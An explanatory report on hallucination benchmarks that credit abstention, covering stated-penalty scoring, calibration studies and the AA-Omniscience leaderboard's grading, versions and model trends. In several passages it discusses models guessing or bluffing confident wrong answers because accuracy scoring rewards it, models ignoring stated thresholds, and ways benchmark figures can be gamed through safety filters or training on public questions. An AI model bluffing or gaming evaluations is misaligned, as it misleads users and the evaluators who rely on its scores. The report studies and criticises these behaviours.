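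The preprint proposes a sentence that a benchmark could add to every question. It includes an instruction to answer only if confidence is above a threshold *t*, and the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and "I don't know". The *Nature* experiment used a shorter text, which Moon reproduces. At a threshold of 75%, the shorter text reads "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%", followed by a statement that an abstention counts as 75% correct. At a threshold of zero, the instruction is never to abstain.

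One version takes points away for errors and the other gives points for abstaining, but they are the same rule on different scales. Adding *L* to every score and dividing by 1 + *L* converts the first into the second:

| Penalty *L* | Threshold *t* | Right / abstain / wrong, with a penalty | Right / abstain / wrong, with a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 / 0 / −1 | 1 / 0.5 / 0 |
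| 3 | 75% | 1 / 0 / −3 | 1 / 0.75 / 0 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 / 0 / −9 | 1 / 0.9 / 0 |

Both scales rank models in the same order, but a poor result looks milder on the reward scale. At *L* = 9, a model that averages −0.5 with the penalty averages 0.85 with the reward, which is less than the 0.90 it would get by abstaining on every question.

The equivalence is also only mathematical, and a model may not do the calculation when deciding whether to answer. According to Moon, a 2026 experiment called I-CALM found that models' decisions to answer depended far more on the reward for abstaining than on the penalty for errors.

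If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily scores best when the penalty is low and a more cautious one scores best when it is high, so developers would have good reason to dispute any value the benchmark used. If the question states the penalty, a single model can adjust how readily it answers and score best whatever the penalty is. The preprint therefore accepts values that are somewhat arbitrary, or even random.

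This requires controllable abstention, meaning that the model must answer more or less readily depending on the threshold it is given. The preprint defines a strict version, "behavioral calibration", in which the model answers if and only if its chance of being right is above *t*. An evaluator can check for this by running the same questions at several thresholds, without asking the model to state its confidence. As *t* rises, the model should attempt fewer questions, and its accuracy on those it attempts should stay above *t*.

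### Four frontier models under stated penalties

For the *Nature* paper, Kalai and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The notes accompanying the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list the OpenAI model as GPT-5.2. The researchers gave each model the questions once with no scoring rule and again with an open rubric at *L* = 0, 1, 3 and 9. For the closed rubric, they could apply all four penalties to the same responses, since the prompt stated no penalty that could affect them. GPT-4.1 graded all the responses using the original SimpleQA instructions. The experiment cost $2,778.56.

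They also tested a simple way to reduce errors. The system asks the model each question twice and replies "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. This should catch many invented answers, but it will miss a falsehood that the model repeats.

The check can't raise a model's accuracy, because all it can do is replace an answer with an abstention. It can still raise the model's score when errors carry a penalty. Suppose it removes ten right answers per hundred questions, which lowers the score by ten points. Each wrong answer it removes adds *L* points, so the score rises overall if the check also removes at least four wrong answers per hundred questions at *L* = 3, or at least two at *L* = 9.

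The models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, all four scored below zero, so a program that declined every question would have scored higher. The negative scores mean that fewer than 75% of the models' attempts were correct when the stated threshold was 75% confidence, and fewer than 90% were correct when it was 90%. It is unclear from the scores whether the models misapplied the rule or overestimated their knowledge.

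### Whether models follow the threshold

Other experiments from 2026 suggest that a change in abstention under an open rubric is weak evidence that the model understands the rule. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) put 1,000 four-option questions to several models and told them to abstain below a confidence threshold that varied from 0 to 100%. With the prompt written for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then generated 20 paraphrases. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold, and the main experiment used the paraphrase that produced the most abstention. Gemma's rank on a benchmark with one fixed wording might therefore depend heavily on that wording.

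GPT-4o erred in the other direction, abstaining on 47% of items at a threshold of 10%, according to Moon. With four options, the most likely answer has at least a 25% chance of being right, so a model that followed the rule would have answered every item.

Moon tested small open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters with the *Nature* wording and looked at individual questions as well as averages. A model that declines a question at a threshold of 50% should also decline it at 90%, unless its estimate of its own chances has changed. One model's decisions broke this kind of rule on up to 40% of the questions. Without the extra line that named "I abstain" as a permitted reply, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered average abstention by 5.5 percentage points instead of raising it.

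To test whether poor self-knowledge was to blame, Moon ran another test in which the model didn't have to judge its own accuracy. The prompt showed the model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, gave the scoring rule and asked whether to answer or abstain. The model only had to compare that probability with the rule's threshold. On a scale where perfect rule-following scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the models averaged 0.037.

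The frontier models adjust to the threshold better than Moon's small ones. On a sample of SimpleQA Verified questions, none of the four finished models in Moon's study abstained detectably more at 90% than at 75%, whereas all the models in the *Nature* experiment abstained more as the threshold rose. For large models, it is still unclear how much of the remaining failure comes from overconfidence and how much from not applying the rule. Moon's test with supplied probabilities would be an easy way to find out.

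### Setting the threshold outside the model

If a model does not apply the threshold, the system can apply it instead. The model always proposes an answer, a separate program estimates the chance that the answer is right, and the system shows the answer only if the estimate is above *t*. Raising *t* then never increases the number of answers shown. The alternative is to train the model itself to abstain, usually by reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward or penalty for each response.

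*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on three open models and three sets of factual questions. One of the training methods, TruthRL, gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and normally 0 for an abstention. The researchers retrained the models with abstention worth −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which should have made a large difference to how often they answered. In eight of nine cases, however, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the three versions, so changing the reward was a poor way to control abstention even with a full retraining each time.

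TruthRL still made fewer errors than a filter placed on the original model when both answered the same share of questions. Zhang and colleagues traced the advantage to better answers rather than better choices about when to abstain. Of the questions that TruthRL declined, the original model would have got 84.3% wrong. The figure was 84.6% for questions declined by a filter that sampled several answers and measured how much their meanings varied.

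They therefore trained the models for accuracy alone and filtered their answers. Their best version, whose filter uses the model's internal activity, had an error rate among its answers 1.5 percentage points lower on average than TruthRL's, and it won 17 of 27 comparisons. This complicates the case against training for accuracy, because rewarding only right answers produces a model that guesses, but a filter can withhold those guesses from the user. However, the accuracy training often weakened the model's signals of confidence, and the filter worked best when the researchers refitted it afterward.

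In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B with a rescaled version of the *Nature* paper's rule. They used thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in training, then tested the model at 65% and 85%, which it had not seen. The reinforcement learning variations they tried brought no consistent gains. A separate selector, trained on 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer was right, did better. On TriviaQA, it answered 30.9% of the questions, and 14.5% of those answers were wrong. A filter based on the original model's own judgment answered 20.2% of the questions, and 23.0% of those answers were wrong.

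On a second set of questions, NQ-Open, the same selector scored lower than always abstaining. Moon had a similar result with a filter tuned on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA, a set of questions about more and less famous subjects. At a threshold of 75%, the filter did worse than giving the model the option to say "I abstain". A filter lets whoever runs the system set the threshold, but the threshold may be miscalibrated for new kinds of questions. Anyone who relies on a filter should test it on questions like those their users ask.

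### Objections

People who ask a chatbot a question almost never tell it to answer only if it is at least 75% confident, so a model could follow stated thresholds perfectly in a test and still guess freely in ordinary use. The preprint partly addresses this by allowing the threshold to go in the system message, the standing instructions that a business gives a model and users normally don't see. A hospital could set its own value there. This doesn't change how a chatbot behaves by default, without such an instruction, which only a closed rubric measures. A benchmark would be most useful if it published results under both open and closed rubrics.

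Nor does one penalty fit every error. Kalai and his co-authors concede that their scheme ignores the size of a mistake, and they defend it as practical and objective. Ravikumar proposes that leaderboards publish results for a whole range of penalties, so that readers can find the one that suits their own use. To show how much the choice matters, Ravikumar rescored the eight models from the original SimpleQA paper. Three of them will do here, with scores in points per hundred questions and each model's rank in brackets:

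| Model | Accuracy | Score at *L* = 1 | Score at *L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7% (1st) | −5.4 (1st) | −53.5 (5th) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% (2nd) | −22.6 (6th) | −83.4 (6th) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7% (7th) | −13.6 (4th) | −32.9 (1st) |

Claude 3 Sonnet moves to first place mainly because it attempted only a quarter of the questions. These models were not told that errors would be penalized, so the table shows how they answer by default, and an open rubric might have changed the order again. Publishing a range also resolves only part of the objection, since every wrong answer within a test still carries the same penalty.

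The preprint acknowledges that the categories correct, incorrect and "I don't know" do not cover hedged answers, such as replies that leave out a doubtful detail, ask a clarifying question or give a range. It calls the scheme a "false trichotomy" that at least improves on a false dichotomy. Stating exact probabilities would be more informative, but it leads to awkward sentences like "I'm 1/365 certain that Kalai's birthday is March 7th." Longer answers are even harder to classify, since a biography may contain fifty true statements and two false ones. For this reason, Ravikumar limits the proposal to questions with discrete answers and acknowledges that much of the unreliability people meet in practice falls outside its scope.

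Another criticism is that scoring matters less than knowledge, because a model that knows more, or can search the web, faces fewer questions on which it has to choose between guessing and abstaining. This is partly right, since a model that answers 90% of questions correctly can be wrong on at most 10%, and better answers accounted for most of TruthRL's advantage in the comparison by Zhang and colleagues. But OpenAI's blog post *Why language models hallucinate* argues that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no available answer. A right-or-wrong test still rewards guessing on the questions a model cannot answer, so developers have reason to work on scoring as well as knowledge.

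Ravikumar also considers the objection that companies have already trained their models to abstain more often without any change to the leaderboards. Ravikumar accepts that this training has helped but conjectures that it doesn't reach cases where a model is confident in a wrong answer. An open rubric might not help in those cases either, since a model that is sure of a falsehood will answer at any threshold.

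Under any score that rewards abstention, a model might decline medical questions in Swahili far more often than in English, and an average would hide the difference. If the model knows less in Swahili, declining is better than inventing an answer, but Swahili speakers still get less help. Ravikumar recommends publishing the abstention rate and attempted accuracy for each group on questions of similar difficulty, which would show whether the extra abstentions are justified.

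### Adoption

In September 2026, Ravikumar listed AA-Omniscience and the FACTS leaderboard as examples of scoring that already takes abstention into account. Both are dedicated tests of factual reliability. Kalai and his co-authors were mainly concerned with the general tests that developers put in their announcements, such as GPQA and SWE-bench. Ravikumar finds that the dominant leaderboards still give no credit for declining to answer. Stated thresholds have so far been used more in research, in experiments like Moon's.

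Ravikumar considers gradual adoption the easiest route. A leaderboard would first publish the new scores next to accuracy, show that they change the ranking in ways that matter, and only then make them the main result. This would also preserve comparisons with older models for a while. The approach would need accurate reference answers, because a model that sensibly declines to answer a faulty question would otherwise score lower than one that gives the erroneous reference answer. An audit of MMLU that Ravikumar cites found errors in 6.49% of questions overall and 57% of virology questions.

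Ravikumar warns that the new scoring would favor companies' own models unless the benchmark supplies a prompt that gets openly released models to abstain in the expected form. Companies can retrain their models to abstain in whatever form a leaderboard recognizes, but evaluators usually run openly released models unmodified, with a fixed prompt.

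## AA-Omniscience: a public ranking that subtracts wrong answers

AA-Omniscience puts part of the proposal by Kalai and his co-authors into practice. Artificial Analysis runs it on new models as they come out and ranks them by net score, in which a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds. The prompt tells the model that abstaining is better than being wrong but doesn't state the penalty, so the rubric is only partly open.

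### Questions written by an automated agent

Jackson and colleagues launched the test in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. They chose the domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages. A typical question asks for the exact court case, software version or physical quantity that a specialist might need, whereas many SimpleQA questions are closer to trivia.

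Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 to write the questions, and people only reviewed and validated its work, whereas OpenAI paid people to write SimpleQA. The agent turned facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, into questions with short, exact answers, then revised or discarded the ones that had problems. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent specified a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the output of the Bingham Canyon copper mine as too ambiguous to repair, and another about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed because it tested knowledge of the document rather than of Python.

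The team also tested each question on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. As with SimpleQA, the error rates therefore don't show how often models are wrong in everyday use.

An agent can add new topics and recent facts far more cheaply than a team of writers can. But GPT-5 wrote and filtered the questions, and Jackson and colleagues concede that the wording may suit OpenAI's models. The questions are all in English, and many of the sources come from the US, the UK and other English-speaking countries. Unlike the SimpleQA paper, theirs does not estimate the share of faulty questions, though Artificial Analysis later corrected some that were ambiguous or mistaken.

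### The prompt, the grades and the score

The model answers without search or documents. Its instructions name the topic and tell it to give only the answer. They also tell it to say so if it does not know or needs more context or tools, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

The paper describes this as telling models to answer only if they are confident, although the prompt never mentions confidence. Answering raises the expected net score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. A model that read the prompt as requiring near certainty would abstain on questions where it had a 70% chance of being right, and would give up an average of 0.4 points each time. Because of the warning, the results also don't show how a model behaves by default.

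A second model then grades the response. For the question about the heating value of coal coke, where the reference answer is 24.8, the paper gives a sample response for each grade:

| Grade | Sample response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | "24.8" | +1 |
| Partially correct | "25" | 0 |
| Incorrect | "28.0 million Btu per short ton" | −1 |
| Not attempted | Not certain of the value without checking a source | 0 |

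With *p* for the number of partially correct responses, and *c*, *i* and *a* for correct, incorrect and not attempted as before, the two main measures are

Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*)

Hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

If *A* is accuracy and *H* is the hallucination rate, both as fractions, then wrong answers make up *H*(1 − *A*) of all questions, so

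Omniscience Index = 100 × [*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)].

This makes it possible to check published figures against each other, or to work out a missing one.

An incorrect answer loses a full point and a partially correct one loses none, but the grading instructions don't separate the two very consistently. Under these instructions, "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is NumPy version 1.5.0, even though the answer is described as correct but incomplete. "100.2 million" is correct for a reference of 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct for a reference of 28 million. A model can also guess without risking a point if it first says it doesn't know the answer. In one sample response, the model says it does not know who proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy, then suggests two names, one of them right. The response is graded as not attempted.

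Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more closely than GPT-5 and two open models did, but they don't publish the rates of agreement. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company has since changed graders twice, moving to Gemini 3 Flash in the first half of 2026 and to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna in August. A new grader can shift the scores. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an index of 40 in June and 43 in August on the same 6,000 questions. The August change of grader is the most likely reason, although a fresh run of the model could also have contributed.

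Each model answers every question once. To justify this, the team ran the test ten times on a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005 in each model's scores. This must refer to the index before it is multiplied by 100, because 0.005 on the published scale would be less than one question in 6,000. The standard deviation is therefore below half a point on the published scale. The repeats measure only the randomness in a model's answers. A different set of 6,000 questions would also change a typical model's score, by up to about two points either way, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better than another.

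### The November 2025 ranking

Of the 36 models in the first ranking, only three scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first at 4.8, followed by GPT-5.1 and xAI's Grok 4. The other 33 gave at least as many wrong answers as right ones.

Grok 4 and GPT-5 (high reasoning setting) had the highest accuracy, at 39% each. When they did not get a question right, Grok 4 gave a wrong answer 64% of the time and GPT-5 81% of the time. The formula above therefore puts Grok 4 near zero and GPT-5 near −10, a gap that an accuracy ranking would not show. Claude 4.1 Opus scored higher than both despite its lower accuracy of 36%, because its hallucination rate was 48%, according to the launch announcement by Jackson and colleagues.

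The paper sorts the models into four types by knowledge and reliability:

| | More reliable | Less reliable |
|---|---|---|
| More knowledge | Claude 4.1 Opus, GPT-5.1, Grok 4 | GPT-5 (minimal reasoning), Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Less knowledge | Claude 4.5 Haiku, Llama 3.1 405B | gpt-oss-120b (high reasoning) |

Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but its accuracy was only 16%, so its index is about −6. Jackson and colleagues suggest that such models may suit systems with search tools, since a model that detects a gap in its knowledge can look up the answer. This is plausible, but they didn't test any models with tools. They also warn that the types are relative to these 36 models and these questions, so a model could change type just because better models were released.

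General ability predicted the ranking poorly. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model from Meta, scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, even though Kimi did better on Artificial Analysis's broader set of tests. Among models with openly available weights, larger ones tended to know more but did not consistently hallucinate less.

The best model also depended on the subject. Claude 4.1 Opus led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences; GPT-5.1 led in business; and Grok 4 led in health and science. Grok 4 Fast, a smaller version, came sixteenth overall but seventh in science. A hospital would do better to look at the health scores than at the overall ranking, but it could not reliably reproduce those scores with the 600 questions the company released publicly, about 14 per topic. Jackson and colleagues advise against using that sample for results by domain or topic.

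### A model that abstains on everything

A program that replied "I don't know" to all 6,000 questions would have scored zero and taken fourth place. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that no model came close to abstaining on every question. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%. For a future version, they suggest deducting half a point for a wrong answer. A model that answered half the questions correctly and half incorrectly would then score 25 instead of zero, so more models would rank above a program that always abstains. But guessing would also raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was better than one in three.

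The silent program's fourth place is defensible if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, because a model with a negative score is then worse on these questions than one that never answers. But the ranking is misleading as a measure of knowledge, or of skill in deciding when to answer, because a silent program has neither.

In May 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported an index of −1 for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. This was the best score in its size class, and the company credited the model's "honest posture" of declining most questions. In August, the same model had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, of any model on the results page of Jackson and colleagues. Together, the two figures imply that it answered at most about 1% of the questions correctly, yet its index was better than that of GPT-5 (high) at launch.

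A larger relative, MiniCPM5-2B, shows more sign of abstaining selectively. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 29% of the questions, got 8% of all questions right and scored −12. Qwen3.5 9B got 16% right and scored −53. These figures imply that MiniCPM5-2B answered about 20% of all questions wrongly, compared with 69% for Qwen3.5 9B. When MiniCPM5-2B did answer, it was right a little over a quarter of the time, against about a fifth for Qwen3.5 9B, so its abstentions removed a somewhat larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Most of its remaining attempts were still wrong, and it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

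Reporting accuracy next to the index is enough to reveal a model that always abstains. But the problem returns when Artificial Analysis combines the figures into its Intelligence Index, a single score for general ability based on nine tests. Instead of the net score, the Intelligence Index uses accuracy on AA-Omniscience, worth up to 10 of the 100 points, and one minus the hallucination rate, worth up to 5. A program that always abstained would get 5.0 points, slightly more than GPT-5 (high), which with its launch results would get 3.9 for accuracy and about 1.0 for avoiding hallucinations.

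This combination can also slightly lower a model's score when it gets one more question right. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and 12 incorrectly, and abstains on 8. Its hallucination rate is 12/20, or 60%, and it scores 8.0 + 2.0 = 10.0 points. If it then correctly answers one of the questions it had declined, its accuracy rises to 81%, but its hallucination rate also rises, to 12/19, or 63%, because the rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly. It now scores 8.1 + 1.84 = 9.94 points, whereas its net score would have risen by a point. The example is close to the results of the leading model in late 2026, which had an accuracy of 79% and answered about 12% of questions incorrectly.

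### Version 1.1

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 public questions and the "saturated" ones, which had become so easy that they no longer separated the models. It also added new questions and corrected some old ones. The Omniscience Index is now called the Net Score and still ranges from −100 to 100.

Most models scored lower on the new version, and Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* attributes this to the change of questions, not to any decline in the models. Take a model with 60 right answers, 30 wrong ones and 10 abstentions, and remove 20 questions that it got right:

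| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right / wrong / abstained | 60 / 30 / 10 | 40 / 30 / 10 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Net score | 30 | 12.5 |
| Hallucination rate | 75% | 75% |

The model gives the same responses to the remaining questions, but its net score falls by more than half. Its hallucination rate stays the same because the calculation excludes correct answers. In practice, the rate can still change between versions because Artificial Analysis also added and corrected questions. Neither measure can be safely compared between versions, and the company warns that the scores are not directly comparable.

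Keeping most questions private protects the test, because training a model on published questions would raise its score on them without improving its knowledge more widely. The company released a new public sample with version 1.1 and compared 86 models' scores on it with their scores on the private questions. The correlation between public and private scores was 0.991, and public scores averaged 0.2 points lower.

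This is good evidence that the public sample is about as hard as the private questions, so outsiders can use it to roughly estimate a model's score. It is weaker evidence about cheating, because the company made the comparison at launch, when developers had presumably had no chance to train on the new public sample. A correlation across 86 models of very different ability would also stay high if one or two had an unfair advantage. The comparison will be more useful as a baseline. If a later model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, training on the public questions would be a likely explanation.

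Private questions are also not completely secret, because a tester has to send them to the company that runs the model. Anthropic required users of Claude Fable 5 to let it keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its private questions on those terms. A developer can keep prompts without training on them, but the tester has to trust the developer not to train on them.

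### Safety refusals and fallback models

Under the AA-Omniscience grading instructions, a response is "not attempted" if the model says it does not know, asks for more context, refuses or returns nothing. A safety refusal therefore earns zero points and lowers the hallucination rate, just as an admission of ignorance does.

Claude Fable 5's safety filters made this a practical problem. Through the programming interface that most testers used, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the tester switched on a "fallback", which passed the prompt to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) switched it on, so Claude Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. The company published one combined score for the two models.

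The choice matters more for the hallucination rate than for the net score. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 an accuracy of 65.4% and a hallucination rate of 63.6%, with the fallback answers included. Suppose that the fallback model's share of right and wrong answers was the same as on the rest of the test. Had the company left the fallback off and counted the 9% as abstentions, the results would have been roughly these:

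| | Fallback answers included | Refusals counted as abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Error rate | 22.0% | 20.0% |
| Hallucination rate | 63.6% | 49.5% |
| Net score | 43.4 | 39.5 |

The hallucination rate would have fallen by 14 percentage points even though Claude Fable 5 was no better at recognizing what it did not know. On a test with many biology questions, a developer could lower this rate just by making its safety filter stricter. The fallback avoids this distortion, but the published rate then partly measures Claude Opus 4.8's behavior.

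Other testers handled the refusals differently. Vals AI published the two sets of scores described earlier, and Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reported separate results for tasks that Claude Fable 5 worked on alone. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the pass rate was 22.8% on those tasks and 17.6% on tasks where Claude Opus 4.8 took over. The combined rate was 22.0%, below the 24.0% scored by a GPT-5.5 system.

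Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to work out what the fallback contributed to the next model's score. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, other Claude models helped with 23 of 267 attempts. Counting those 23 as failures lowered the score from 85.02% to 79.03%, a difference of 16 attempts, so 16 of the 23 had succeeded.

The combined score may be the most useful one for someone choosing a product that has the same fallback switched on. Someone who wants to know whether the model itself abstains sensibly needs the flagged questions removed, or at least counted separately. The issue remains in version 1.1 of the ranking, where the leading entries still have "Default Fallback" in their names.

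### Two hallucination rates of zero

In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues' results page listed Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus with the lowest hallucination rates, at 0%. Taken literally, this would mean that neither model answered any of the 6,000 hard questions wrongly.

The zero rate is almost certainly an error. Jackson and colleagues had reported a rate of 48% for Claude 4.1 Opus on the same test four months earlier. If the rate had been zero, the model's index would have equaled its accuracy of about 36, putting it in first place, but on the March page Gemini 3.1 Pro was first with 33. Both Claude models are also missing from the page's underlying tables of accuracy and hallucination rates, which list well over 200 other entries. The website most likely treated a missing value as zero and then ranked the lowest numbers first. The lowest rate in the table is 25%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku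 with reasoning switched off.

Anyone who added the two zeros to a chart of Anthropic's models over time would conclude that the company had solved the problem in 2025 and that the problem had returned with its next release.

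## How the rates moved over successive Claude, GPT and Gemini models

The best net score on AA-Omniscience rose from 4.8 in November 2025 to 67 in December 2026, but Artificial Analysis changed the test twice in that time. It replaced the grader on August 6, 2026, and the question set in October, with the move from version 1 to version 1.1. Comparing the first score with the last would mix changes in the models with changes in the test, so it is safer to compare models within each of the three periods.

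The net score is right answers minus wrong ones per 100 questions, so subtracting it from accuracy gives the number of wrong answers. GPT-5.5, for example, had an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, so it gave 37 wrong answers per 100 questions.

### November 2025 to July 2026

Many of these models have several reasoning settings, which control how much the model reasons before it answers. From lowest to highest, the settings are "low", "medium", "high", "xhigh" and "max". Artificial Analysis scores each one separately.

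| Model and setting | Date | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Nov. 2025 | 36% | 48% | 5 | 31 |
| GPT-5 (high) | Nov. 2025 | 39% | 81% | −10 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Early 2026 | 54% | 88% | 13 | 41 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March 2026 | 55% | 50% | 33 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 20 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max, with fallback) | June 2026 | 61% | 55% | 40 | 21 |

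Claude Fable 5's accuracy of about 61% is calculated from the net score of 40 that Artificial Analysis reported and the hallucination rate of 55% that The Decoder reported. The table also isn't perfectly uniform, because Artificial Analysis had already changed graders once in the first half of 2026.

Accuracy rose by 18 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and wrong answers fell by 12 per 100 questions. GPT-5.5 was no more likely to abstain. Of the 43 questions per 100 that it didn't answer correctly, it answered 37 wrongly and abstained on 6.

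Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about as many questions correctly as Gemini 3 Pro but gave little more than half as many wrong answers. Accuracy alone doesn't show this improvement. On its March 2026 results page, Artificial Analysis listed accuracy of 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 56% for Gemini 3 Pro.

Anthropic started with the most cautious of the three models. The net score of its Opus line then rose from 5 to 10 with Claude Opus 4.5 and to 26 with Claude Opus 4.7, which came second to Gemini 3.1 Pro on Jackson and colleagues' April page. Claude Fable 5 took first place in June with a score of 40, but it belongs to a separate line that cost twice as much per token (the unit of text that companies bill for) as Claude Opus 4.8. The rise from 5 to 40 therefore partly reflects a move to a more expensive class of model.

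### Fewer wrong answers, higher hallucination rate

GPT-5.5 has a higher hallucination rate than GPT-5, 86% against 81%, and someone who saw only those two figures would probably conclude that OpenAI's models had become less reliable. The full counts per 100 questions look like this:

| | GPT-5 (high) | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 39 | 57 |
| Wrong | 49 | 37 |
| Abstained or partially correct | 12 | 6 |
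| Hallucination rate | 49 / 61 = 81% | 37 / 43 = 86% |

The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not correct. As the model learned more, responses that were not correct fell from 61 to 43 per 100 questions. Wrong answers fell by 12 per 100, or a quarter. The rate still rose, because that was a slightly smaller percentage drop than the one in all responses that were not correct.

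The higher rate is still informative. When GPT-5 failed to give a correct answer, it abstained or gave a partly correct one about a fifth of the time, while GPT-5.5 did so about a seventh of the time. GPT-5.5 may be more inclined to bluff, or it may have more trouble recognizing that it doesn't know the answers to the questions it still misses. Once a model has learned the easier facts, what remains is obscure facts and facts it has learned wrongly.

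The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 5 beat Claude Opus 4.8 by 7 points on the net score even though its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50%. This is possible only if accuracy rose a lot. If Claude Opus 5's net score at launch was in the thirties, as its later score of 37 suggests, it gave about ten more right answers per 100 questions than Claude Opus 4.8 and two or three more wrong ones. More than half of the 14-point rise would have happened without any extra wrong answers, because the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and there were fewer of those.

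The Decoder's explanation was that the model answers more often when it is uncertain. This is probably right, and many of the extra answers were evidently correct, so the change improves a net score. Whether a hospital would want the same change depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do there, and the hallucination rate doesn't help with that decision.

### What the new grader did to the rates

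Artificial Analysis (2026) switched the grading to GPT-5.6 Luna on August 6 because the model agreed well with human judgment, and applied the change to all its published scores. It described the effect as small, with most models moving by less than a point on the Intelligence Index. But AA-Omniscience is only one of the tests in that index, so a shift of several points on it can almost disappear in the total. Claude Fable 5 shows how large the shift could be:

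| Claude Fable 5 (max, with fallback) | June | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | About 61% | 65.4% |
| Wrong per 100 | 21 | 22 |
| Hallucination rate | 55% | 63.6% |
| Net score | 40 | 43 |

The most likely explanation is that the new grader marked as correct about four answers per 100 that the old one had marked as partially correct. The number of wrong answers barely changed and the net score improved, but the hallucination rate rose by almost nine points. Claude Opus 5's rate also rose. It was 50% at launch, and the 61% accuracy and net score of 37 that Artificial Analysis listed in August imply a rate of about 62%.

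A chart of hallucination rates across the summer of 2026 would therefore show Anthropic's models getting worse in August, when the models may not have changed. The number of wrong answers per 100 questions changed much less under the new grader, at least for Claude Fable 5, which is another reason to prefer that measure for following a model family over time.

### August and September 2026

The next two Claude and GPT releases came out while the old questions and the new grader were both in use.

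| Model and setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61% | 62% | 37 | 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 (max, with fallback) | 65.4% | 63.6% | 43 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max, with fallback) | 67.2% | 72.6% | 43 | 24 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | About 58% | 92% | About 19 | About 39 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | About 62% | 51% | About 43 | About 19 |

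Claude Fable 5.1 gave 1.8 more right answers per 100 questions than Claude Fable 5, and 1.8 more wrong ones. On a test of 6,000 questions, that is about 108 more of each. As Artificial Analysis notes, the net score stayed level, because a right answer and a wrong one cancel out. With a stricter penalty of three points for each wrong answer, Claude Fable 5 would score −0.6 and Claude Fable 5.1 would score −4.2.

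A change in the fallback complicates this comparison. Questions that the safety filters flagged went to Claude Opus 4.8 when Artificial Analysis tested Claude Fable 5, but to either Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5 when it tested Claude Fable 5.1. An upper estimate assumes that 9% of questions went to a fallback again, that Claude Opus 5 answered all of them, and that it got ten more right per 100 than Claude Opus 4.8. The better fallback would then account for 0.9 of the 1.8 extra right answers per 100 questions, or half the gain, but very little of the rise in wrong answers.

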